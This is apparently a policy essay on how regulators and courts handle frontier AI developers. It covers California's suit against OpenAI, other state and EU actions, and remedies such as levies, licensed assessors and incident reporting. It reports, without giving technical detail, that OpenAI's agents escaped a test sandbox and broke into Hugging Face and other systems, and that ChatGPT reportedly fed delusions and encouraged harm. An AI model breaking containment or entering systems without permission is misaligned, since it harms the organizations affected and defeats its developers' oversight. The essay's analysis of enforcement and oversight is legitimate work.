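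OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. The state disagrees and points to an agent that hacked into an Australian government health-statistics portal in June. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the company's objection that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

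The independent work left out questions that a judge will need answered to decide whether OpenAI was careless. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI gave the research groups METR and Redwood Research access to records covering only 18 days, although it had detected irregular activity as early as May. The researchers agreed not to examine how well the safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem.

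California's most striking figure, the 80 incidents, came from OpenAI itself. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment. Meta has since disclosed an incident too. A developer that keeps quiet gives an attorney general less to put in a complaint, so the suit could lead other companies to disclose less. The state would answer that OpenAI's disclosures were incomplete, but the lawsuit may still discourage rivals from publishing, whatever the reason for it.

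### Why the state relied on general law

The complaint makes two claims under laws that predate frontier AI. The state alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about how carefully it tests its models and by letting agents enter other people's systems. The state also claims public nuisance, which covers harm to a community or a considerable number of people. It argues that the danger from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

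SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, was poorly suited to the July hack. It requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", a narrow term. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that an incident counts if someone dies or is injured because a model escapes control or an intruder tampers with its weights, or if a catastrophic risk comes about. Nobody was hurt in July, and KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official of the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the hack "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI apparently did not have to report it under SB 53.

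The complaint accuses OpenAI of ignoring its internal policies, so the state might have been able to claim under SB 53 that the company broke its own safety framework or made false statements about risk. But the state would have had to tie the conduct to a catastrophic risk as the law defines it and overcome the good-faith defense. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a statement can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, whatever the company intended.

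The general law also offers more remedies. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants court orders, the return of money gained through unfair competition, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty would depend on how the court counted violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two OpenAI entities in the complaint, the total would be $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. In New Mexico's case against Meta, though, the jury found 75,000 violations, and the same number here would cost each defendant $187.5 million.

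The drawback is that neither general law specifies how a developer should test a model. The court will have to decide whether OpenAI's precautions were reasonable, probably after hearing rival experts, and a richer side's spending matters most in that kind of contest. Public nuisance is also a disputed basis for suing technology companies. A public nuisance claim succeeded against Meta in New Mexico, but Meta is appealing.

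Nine lawyers, including Attorney General Bonta, signed the complaint, more than the entire staff planned for SB 53. They may not all work on the case full-time, but it appears that an office short of staff can still find lawyers for a case it cares about. Technical help is harder to assess from outside. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that, a year before he sued, Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

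California also depends on the industry it is suing. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The governor or legislature may therefore have a reason to want a mild settlement. Attorney General Bonta is more independent because voters elect him separately.

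### The other state suits

Florida was the first to sue, and in the *Complaint* (2026), dated June 1, its Attorney General accuses several OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman, of deceiving families about ChatGPT's safety. The state had earlier reviewed ChatGPT's conversations with the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025. Suing Altman personally is unusual compared with the securities cases, where regulators more often leave the staff of big firms alone. He has reserved the right to argue that Florida's courts have no jurisdiction over him.

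Some of Florida's evidence came from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports that much of the material about Altman, including the diary of OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, became public at the trial in May. Musk could afford lawyers and discovery on a scale that few states can match. A regulator that waits for a rich private litigant to sue first gets documents for free, but it can't choose which ones the litigant requests.

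OpenAI first responded to Florida's lawsuit by moving it to federal court. The complaint relied only on state law, but one of its ten counts drew on a federal rule about children's data, and OpenAI argued that this made the whole case federal. Judges had already rejected similar attempts by Meta, TikTok and Discord. In September the federal judge sent the Florida case back to state court too (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The attempt took up about ten weeks, and Florida had accused the company of seeking only delay.

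Two weeks later the state asked for much more. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), it wants a temporary order that would stop OpenAI from developing any new model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party. It also wants to bar the company from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida. A few days before the request, OpenAI had announced a pause in training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* reported that the judge had not yet ruled. It would be remarkable for a Florida county court to restrict research in San Francisco, and a judge may well prefer to rule only on what happens in the state.

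On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints contain large identical passages and that the states share counsel. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, fed delusions, and encouraged or failed to discourage suicide and violence. The complaints also mention the July incident, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how the company tests agents.

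OpenAI replied that its product has age-specific protections that many rivals lack, and that it wants rules for the whole industry, not just one company. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans and that 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. OpenAI can point to the Republican majority to question the states' motives, though later suits by Democrats in Oregon and California have made that harder.

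Oregon sued OpenAI on November 17, a day after California. It wants at least $2.035 billion, about 16 times the $125 million it expects from its settlement with Meta. KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports that no particular incident in Oregon led to the suit, and that state officials drew on cases from around the country. They say that the safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens, released in August, are easy to bypass, and that it did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide or self-harm.

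Anyone with an account can test a claim like that. This makes the ChatGPT cases easier for a small office than California's case, in which nearly all the evidence is inside the company. But the states still have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm and show what OpenAI knew about the danger. For that they need internal company documents as much as California does.

### What coordination saves and what it costs

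The states had worked together before the October suits. In June, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported a joint investigation covering a wide range of topics. Tom's Hardware counted 42 attorneys general behind the subpoena. A joint subpoena costs each office less than a separate one would, and it is harder for a company to ignore.

Smaller offices save even more by sharing counsel. A consumer team as small as Nebraska's could hardly develop a novel case against a frontier developer while doing its other work. Iowa's chief deputy attorney general, Blankinship, recommended hiring the law firm Kibler Fowler & Cave on a contingency fee for the state's OpenAI investigation and any resulting lawsuit. He called the arrangement cost effective and said a normal procurement process was not feasible. Florida hired one of the firms that had represented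 Texas against Meta, according to Keller Postman's *Florida Files First in the Nation Lawsuit Against OpenAI and Sam*.

A state that files separately keeps its own law, court and control over any settlement. In the contest model, a small state has a 14% chance of winning, and pooling budgets and claims with other states doesn't improve it. In a single joint trial, the states would get everything or nothing. If eight such states sued separately and the results were independent, the chance that at least one of them won would be about 70%. The average total award and the developer's total spending are the same either way.

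An early win for one state is worth more than the award, because it puts evidence on the public record and encourages the other states. The developer knows this, so it would spend more on the first trial than that case alone justified, or pay the leading state generously to settle before a verdict. The outcomes of the cases also wouldn't be independent, because the complaints share wording and arguments. A Kansas ruling that rejected the shared legal theory would not bind a judge in Montana, but OpenAI's lawyers would cite it.

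Separate suits also duplicate costs. Including Florida's, nine state courts are now considering many of the same claims. Each court may have to decide which documents OpenAI must produce, and each state needs lawyers who can appear in its court. The shared firm can reuse its briefs, but so can OpenAI, the only party to every case. Unlike the Meta litigation, the October suits have no lead states to try the case for everyone, so a state that can't staff a long trial may have to accept whatever settlement OpenAI offers.

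### Developers as plaintiffs

In December 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. No regulator had accused xAI of breaking the law. The company argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets and to speak against its will. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

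xAI did better in Colorado, without a court judgment. Colorado's 2024 AI law, due to take effect in June 2026, would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems used for decisions such as hiring and lending. In April 2026 xAI sued to stop it, and two weeks later the US Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side. The state agreed to hold off enforcement, and in May the legislature replaced the law with a narrower one that starts in 2027.

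The lawsuit was only one cause of that retreat. Colorado's lawmakers had already postponed the law once, and the governor and many businesses wanted to change it. But the episode shows how a state can lose an ambitious law before enforcing it, if it has to defend the law against both a rich company and the federal government.

xAI has now sued three states, most recently Minnesota. Its lawyers learn from each case which constitutional arguments judges take seriously, while each state has to learn this separately. The Justice Department's help adds to the imbalance because the department has more experience in federal court than any other litigant. States can respond by sharing lawyers and research for the defense, as they did in the ChatGPT cases.

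### The negotiated route and OpenAI's restructuring

In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware had a much stronger position against OpenAI than they would have had in court. The company had begun as a nonprofit and wanted to turn its business into a for-profit corporation. It is based in San Francisco and incorporated in Delaware, and both states supervise charities. The two officials could complicate or even stop the plan, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025).

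Delay also favored the regulators, unlike in most enforcement cases, because SoftBank had made part of a $40 billion investment depend on OpenAI completing the change by the end of 2025. The two attorneys general reviewed the plan for months. In September they wrote to OpenAI about ChatGPT's safety, citing a murder-suicide in Connecticut and the suicide of a 16-year-old Californian, and met senior members of its legal team. OpenAI announced parental controls that week, though the teenager's parents had also just sued the company.

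OpenAI's restructuring went ahead in October 2025 with conditions. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the new corporation's board. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report, Bonta signed a binding agreement that also required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Delaware's attorney general sought independent advice from an investment bank on financial questions, such as how large a stake the nonprofit should receive.

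A bank can value a shareholding but can't judge whether a safety committee would stop a risky test. Bonta told the Standard that his office cared about the outcome and let the company decide how to make ChatGPT safer. That approach is sensible for an office with few engineers, but it leaves the regulator with little to measure. Less than a year after the agreement, hundreds of the company's agents escaped a test environment, despite the committee. Neither of the two claims in Bonta's lawsuit is for breach of the agreement.

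Negotiation got results from OpenAI faster than any of the lawsuits has so far. It worked because the company needed something that only the regulators could give, and they lost that leverage once they gave it. A state could recreate some of that leverage by requiring developers to apply for permission more often, for instance before releasing a model, but none of the three state AI laws does so.

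### The European Union and Italy

By mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Both had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and got into other organizations' systems. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as early as December.

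The companies may answer that the AI Act does not apply. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers the tests in question. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that the tests became real-world testing when the agents got onto the live internet, but OpenAI meant to keep them in a closed environment, and the real-world testing rule seems to be written for planned trials.

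The Commission has a better argument about the model that was already public. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI was testing two models, one of which it had already released. Once a powerful general-purpose model is on the market, the developer must assess and reduce its serious risks. If that duty continues while the company runs further tests on the same model, the exemption would protect only the unreleased one. But the agents worked together, so separating what each model did could require the logs that the Commission has not yet seen.

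A dispute about the exemption could last years before anyone considers whether the tests were safe. It would mainly be about how to interpret the text, which suits the Commission's lawyers better than a technical dispute would. But if the Commission lost, it could not regulate most in-house testing.

In December 2024, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million, finding among other things that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without a proper legal basis. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was almost 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

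The Garante had achieved more with a temporary order in March 2023, when it told OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and the company took ChatGPT offline in the country. The service came back about four weeks later, after OpenAI added clearer privacy information, a way for users to object to training on their data, and an age check for new users. OpenAI lost customers while the service was offline, whereas delay during the appeal over the fine cost it very little. However, an urgent order carries more risk of error because the regulator acts before it has tested its evidence.

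### When the government holds the stronger hand

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department differed from a compliance dispute because the government did not have to prove a violation before acting. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger government systems, although nobody had accused Anthropic of breaking an AI safety law.

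Anthropic had to go to court to remove its designation as a supply chain risk, so the burden that state attorneys general carry in AI cases fell on the developer. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October, the company asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

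In August, a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic against a parallel designation under a different law, finding it unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The two results suggest that even a well-funded developer's success in court depends on which statute the government uses and how closely judges are willing to examine a national security claim.

Several features of this case would help an AI regulator: the decision took effect before any trial, the company had to bring the challenge, and the government was an important customer. If the California court is right, the same features also let officials punish a company for a position it took in contract talks. A legislature that gave its AI regulator similar powers would have to limit the grounds for using them and require written reasons that a court could check.

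### Reading an unfinished record

The table lists the latest main step in each dispute.

| Dispute | Who started it | Latest main step |
|---|---|---|
| California and OpenAI, testing of agents | Regulator | Suit filed November 16, 2026 |
| Florida and OpenAI, ChatGPT | Regulator | Back in state court; request to halt new models filed in September 2026 |
| Eight states and OpenAI, ChatGPT | Regulators | Suits filed October 14, 2026 |
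| Oregon and OpenAI, ChatGPT | Regulator | Suit filed November 17, 2026 |
| xAI and California, training data | Developer | Judge refused to block the law, March 2026 |
| xAI and Colorado, AI discrimination | Developer | Legislature replaced the law, May 2026 |
| OpenAI's restructuring, California and Delaware | Developer, by seeking approval | Agreement, October 2025 |
| European Commission, OpenAI and Anthropic | Regulator | Formal investigations planned, December 2026 |
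| Italy and OpenAI, personal data | Regulator | Court annulled the fine, March 2026 |
| Anthropic and the US government | Developer, after the designation | Government won one case and lost the other; rehearing requested |

Complaints give one side's account, and California states that its complaint rests on "information and belief", the usual phrase for facts that a plaintiff can't yet know directly. Complaints are reliable evidence of what regulators choose to allege and which laws they use. So far, the states have relied mainly on consumer protection and public nuisance law, and none of the suits over ChatGPT or agents includes a claim for a penalty under a frontier AI statute. That may change once the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January.

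It is too early to calculate a win rate. The few finished disputes have little in common, and include a negotiated approval, an annulled privacy fine and a law that its own legislature withdrew. The list is also selective. At least 11 states have sued OpenAI, but other offices may have looked at the same facts and decided they couldn't afford to sue, and they would have had no reason to announce that. All the state suits in the table are against the same defendant, so they aren't evidence of how a poorer or more cooperative developer would fare.

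Changes in the companies' conduct are hard to trace to the lawsuits. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August and paused its most advanced training in September. By then it faced Florida's suit and the joint subpoena, but also dozens of private suits, the aftermath of the July hack and, according to Mission Local, a letter from more than 1,000 employees of AI companies calling for slower development.

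The first informative results will probably be procedural. If the San Francisco court orders OpenAI to produce records of all 80 incidents, other regulators will learn that a state can get such records by suing under general law. If the court narrows the request to the Hugging Face attack, they will learn that a developer can admit to many incidents and still withhold most of the details.

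## Rules and institutions meant to offset the imbalance

Before the first rulings, a legislature can give the regulator more money, better experts or a right to obtain information from developers, and can make violations easier to prove. Regulators have hardly used these measures against AI companies yet, so most of the evidence on how well they work comes from other industries.

### Paying for enforcement

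New York makes large frontier developers pay the running costs of the new AI office in its Department of Financial Services, which already charges banks and insurers for their supervision. A levy protects an office from state budget cuts and costs developers little. If five developers shared the $2.2 million that California plans to spend each year on enforcing SB 53, each would owe $440,000, less than 0.1% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. But New York's levy funds only the new office, and the attorney general, who has to bring the lawsuits, still depends on the ordinary budget.

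The European Union charges the largest online platforms a yearly fee for their supervision under its Digital Services Act, a law on online content. The Commission estimates the cost of supervision and divides it according to each service's number of EU users, up to 0.05% of the company's worldwide net income. The first round of fees came to about €45 million. Meta and TikTok challenged theirs, and the EU's General Court annulled them in September 2025 because the Commission had set its method for counting users in decisions about individual companies, when the act required a general regulation. The judges did not object to the fee itself, and the fees stayed in place while the Commission corrected the error.

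The AI Act has no supervisory fee like the one in the Digital Services Act. A legislature that wanted one should write the formula into the statute, because a rich company can afford to contest the fee. It should also avoid the Digital Services Act's cap based on profit, under which a company that reports a loss pays nothing and its profitable competitors cover its share. Some frontier developers spend so much on computing that they might never pay under such a cap.

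Industry funding can make a regulator lenient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies for reviews since 1992, under agreements with the industry that also set deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a banking regulator, was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, which could switch to a different regulator. Washington Mutual, which provided between 12% and 15% of the agency's revenue, failed in 2008, and Congress abolished the agency two years later.

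An AI regulator funded equally by five developers would depend on each for a fifth of its income, so the danger is greater than it was in banking. But a developer can't choose its regulator as those banks could. The FDA's experience suggests that the targets industry negotiated did more harm than its money did, so a levy is safer if companies have no say in the regulator's goals or budget. Regulators that depend on yearly appropriations also face pressure, through the legislators who vote on their funding. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

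#### Pooled enforcement

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission sole power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models, so the 27 member states don't each need a team that can test a model. American states pool enforcement case by case. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House of Representatives in July with Democrat Lori Trahan, would let state attorneys general sign up to receive developers' reports and referrals from a federal office.

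In the contest model used earlier, combining budgets and claims did not change a small state's chance of winning, but sharing a cost that every state would otherwise duplicate raises it. Suppose eight states each have 2 to spend on a claim worth 100, and each needs the same technical analysis, which costs 1. If they split the bill, each gets the full analysis and has 1.875 left instead of 1, and its chance of winning rises from 14% to 17%. States could therefore gain from a joint laboratory or a shared expert even if they sue separately.

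Pooling also gives the industry, or a foreign government that supports it, a single office to pressure. American states have some protection from this because each attorney general can still sue alone, as New Mexico did against Meta.

#### Who pays the lawyers

A rule that makes the losing company pay the state's costs would help most with small penalties. In the earlier example, the state spent 2 to win an award of 1, so it would lose 1 even if it was certain to win. If the company also had to repay the 2, the state would break even with a two-in-three chance of winning. Federal antitrust law already lets states recover their costs when they win a court order, and it generally does not make a losing state pay the company's costs. Judges award only reasonable fees, which addresses a possible objection from companies that the rule would encourage officials to run up bills.

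However, if a developer challenges a state law and proves that the law violates its constitutional rights, it can usually make the state pay its lawyers under a federal civil-rights statute. After the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors in 2011, the state paid the industry's lawyers more than $1 million, about half of what it now plans to spend each year on enforcing SB 53.

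In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs who win only a preliminary injunction against a state law can't collect legal fees from the state if it then repeals the law. A state can therefore limit what it owes by backing down early, as Colorado did after xAI sued. This protects the state's budget but gives it a reason to abandon a law that might have survived. A legislature that expects a challenge could set aside money for the other side's fees when it passes the law, so that the payment doesn't come out of the enforcement budget.

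### Borrowing technical skill

The AI Act gives the Commission a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Commission a formal alert. The Commission can then evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model and its source code. It can fine a developer that refuses. For AI models, these rules give the Commission the legal basis it lacked when it tried to impose an outside trustee on Microsoft.

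The Commission has been able to use these powers only since August 2026, so there is little evidence of how they work in practice. The act requires experts to be independent of every provider, which will exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best. The Commission can widen the pool by looking for experience in testing complex systems rather than knowledge of one company's model. Checking documents against software, as the engineers on Microsoft's technical committee did, doesn't require having worked for the developer.

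American judges can already appoint a neutral expert, and both the federal rules and California's evidence code let them divide the cost between the parties. They rarely appoint one. When Cecil and Willging surveyed federal judges for the Federal Judicial Center in the early 1990s, only about a fifth had ever done so. In 1996, a judge in the silicone breast implant litigation appointed four scientists to review claims that the implants caused disease. Their 1998 report found no established link and weakened thousands of claims.

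Nearly all the judges in the survey said that the outcome had matched the expert's advice, so an expert whom neither side chose comes close to deciding the case. Judges can limit this influence by asking the expert narrow questions and letting both sides cross-examine her. A regulator probably still gains from the arrangement, because the judge will depend less on the developer's experts.

#### Licensed private assessors

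In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private companies to regulate AI developers. Each developer would have to buy supervision from a licensed regulator of its choice. The government would set the required results, check the regulators and withdraw the licenses of those that failed. Private regulators could pay salaries that a public agency can't match, and competition would push them to reach the required level of safety more cheaply.

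In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a voluntary system. A developer that joined a licensed private body and met its standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm its customers caused with its models. This protection gives companies a reason to join, but it could also block the lawsuits that states and victims now use to get documents from developers.

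A company that chooses and pays its assessor will tend to pick a lenient one. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy on 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants had hired their own pollution auditors. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. Rechecking would be harder for AI because the risk from a model is harder to measure than pollution, but random assignment and a central fund would work the same way.

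*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that developers pay their fees into a fund run by the regulator, and that no assessor earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Government examiners would do all the assessments at first. Private assessors would join only in fields where officials certify that there are enough of them. In the last phase, the government would assign one of the two assessors for each type of risk. Only the government could judge whether a developer's safety plan was adequate.

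The FRONTIER Act relies on licensing and would require the Commerce Department to revoke an assessor's license if models the assessor had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had found the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. The bill would also make assessors immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim proves willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Immunity may draw companies into a new and risky business, but it removes a reason for them to be careful. ARI would allow limited protection from lawsuits only while government examiners duplicate the assessors' work.

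### Getting the facts

Registration lets a regulator know which companies to watch. Incident reports are more useful, but only if the law defines an incident well. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control of a frontier model as an incident, even if no one is injured, so it would probably cover the July hack by OpenAI's agents. SB 53 apparently did not cover it.

A developer that has to report its failures may be giving the state grounds for a complaint, as OpenAI did when it told California about 80 escapes. Aviation regulators have dealt with a similar problem. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, and they have sent well over a million. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days. It receives the reports without names and can learn from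 them, but can't use them to punish the sender.

An AI law could protect prompt accident reports and punish concealment. ARI would not penalize a company for a truthful disclosure alone, and would protect one that corrects its own filing errors in good faith. The state could still sue over the underlying conduct. Developers would still be nervous about reporting, but hiding an incident would be more expensive than disclosing it.

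Employees can reveal what a company does not disclose. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission exposed 7%. In health care, where an insider can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards.

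SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation but offers no reward. The SEC pays informants 10% to 30% of large penalties. At those rates, an informant would get at most $300,000 for a single SB 53 violation, which may not persuade a well-paid engineer to risk a career. Protection still matters for those who act from conscience. A June draft of federal AI legislation would have protected both employees and contractors, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. The later FRONTIER Act omits this protection, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, so an employee could report an incident to the government and then lose her job. Companies worry that staff will leak trade secrets, but a law can limit its protection to reports made to officials.

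#### Audits as evidence

Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Auditors see the company from inside, so they can find systems that officials don't know to ask about. The June draft that DLA Piper describes would also have required assessors to refer any case of imminent catastrophic risk to the US attorney general and state attorneys general.

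An audit report is less useful in court if its author can't testify, as the members of Microsoft's technical committee could not. An AI law should therefore let auditors testify and give the regulator their working papers. The developer's staff may then cooperate less with auditors, but a legal duty to answer auditors' questions would partly offset this.

A developer will also cite a favorable audit as proof that its statements about risk were reasonable, and the state will have to show why the auditor was wrong. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposed that compliance with a federal regime should not give a developer immunity or a legal presumption in its favor. ARI takes the same position on examinations. Even without a formal safe harbor, a judge or jury could find a clean audit persuasive, so how the auditor was chosen still matters.

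#### Evidence that a company withholds

If a company disobeys an order to produce evidence, a US federal court can treat the disputed fact as proved. Under California's evidence code, judges and juries should distrust weak evidence from a party that could have offered something stronger. In the case against OpenAI, the state could use this rule if the company offered a summary of an incident but withheld the logs.

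The EU has gone further for people injured by defective products. From December 9, 2026, member states must let courts presume that a product, including software, was defective if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence. Courts can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove one. These rules do not cover a regulator's penalty case, but a legislature could adopt similar ones for that purpose.

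Rules that let a court assume missing records were unfavorable to the developer can punish innocent gaps, since a company running thousands of experiments can't keep every log forever. The U.S. Federal Rules of Civil Procedure let a jury make that assumption about lost electronic records only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them, which is hard for a regulator to prove. A better approach for AI is to list in the statute the records a developer must keep, so that a missing record is a violation whatever the motive.

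### Burden of proof and standard of review

The AI Act already puts part of the burden of proof on developers. If a company has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model, the law presumes that the model has the capabilities that bring the strictest duties, and the company must argue otherwise. Officials therefore need only one number to start. Shifting the burden this way costs the public almost nothing, yet in the contest model it can have as much effect as a far larger budget.

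Chemical regulation in the United States shows how a heavy burden of proof can limit a regulator. A 1976 law required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to justify any ban with substantial evidence and show that it had chosen the least burdensome way of controlling the risk. The agency spent about ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, a known cause of cancer. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban, partly because the agency had not adequately considered milder measures. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office found that the EPA had restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals under the law in nearly three decades. Congress removed the "least burdensome" test in 2016.

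Developers can fairly object that nobody knows how to prove a general-purpose model safe. If they had to do so before every release, a regulator could block any model by remaining unconvinced. A legislature can avoid this by shifting the burden of proof to the developer only for facts in the developer's own records, and only after the regulator has produced some evidence of a problem. The EU's merger commitments work this way. An AI developer would have to show what tests it ran and what they found, and the regulator would still have to prove that this fell short of the law.

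When a developer challenges an agency's decision in court, the standard of review matters. American courts often ask only whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", meaning that officials ignored important facts or gave no rational explanation. Some statutes instead require "substantial evidence", meaning enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion. Despite its name, this is a lower standard than showing that something is more likely true than not. Both tests favor the regulator because the judge does not weigh the technical evidence afresh, but a bad decision can survive if officials explained it well.

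### Specialized tribunals and the right to a jury

A specialized tribunal can save a regulator from teaching each new judge how AI models work. Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal hears challenges to competition decisions, and its panels can include economists and accountants. It is independent of the agency whose decisions it reviews, as is the Nigerian tribunal that upheld Meta's fine.

American agencies often brought penalty cases before judges on their own staff. A 2015 *Wall Street Journal* analysis found that the SEC won about 90% of its contested cases before its own judges and 69% in federal court. Urska Velikonja later found no robust evidence that the SEC's judges were biased, since the agency sent different kinds of cases to each forum. A developer would still have reason to distrust a judge employed by the agency bringing the case.

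The US Supreme Court restricted these in-house cases in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). The SEC had fined George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, and his firm $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before one of its own judges. The Court ruled 6–3 that the Seventh Amendment entitled him to a jury, because the SEC's claim resembled an ordinary fraud suit and the fine was meant to punish him rather than to repay investors. The Court did not overturn *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which let an agency impose fines for breaches of workplace-safety rules that had no counterpart in common law.

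An AI regulator created by Congress would therefore have to take at least some penalty cases to court. A claim that a developer lied about a model's risks looks much like fraud. A fine for filing an incident report late looks more like the fines in *Atlas Roofing*, though a developer would contest this. Orders to change or withdraw a model fall outside the ruling, because the right to a jury covers claims for money that courts of law traditionally heard. The Seventh Amendment doesn't bind the states, so New York and Illinois can keep their agency hearings on registration unless their own constitutions forbid it.

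A jury trial can work in a regulator's favor, as New Mexico's case against Meta showed, and a developer that fears one may offer more to settle. But a jury trial costs more than a hearing before an expert tribunal, so a small team that must go before juries can bring fewer cases.

### Stopping a model before trial

An interim order stops conduct while the dispute continues, so delay hurts the company instead of the public. The US government showed how strong this power can be in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Ten days earlier, President Trump had asked agencies to design a voluntary review of new models. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

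Anthropic had as little as 90 minutes to comply with the export-control order on Fable 5, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, and it restored the model worldwide 19 days after the order. The government published neither its criteria nor any specific threat. The law firm HSF Kramer notes in *License to model* (2026) that officials had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model, and that Anthropic cooperated instead of suing. In return for the government lifting the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models.

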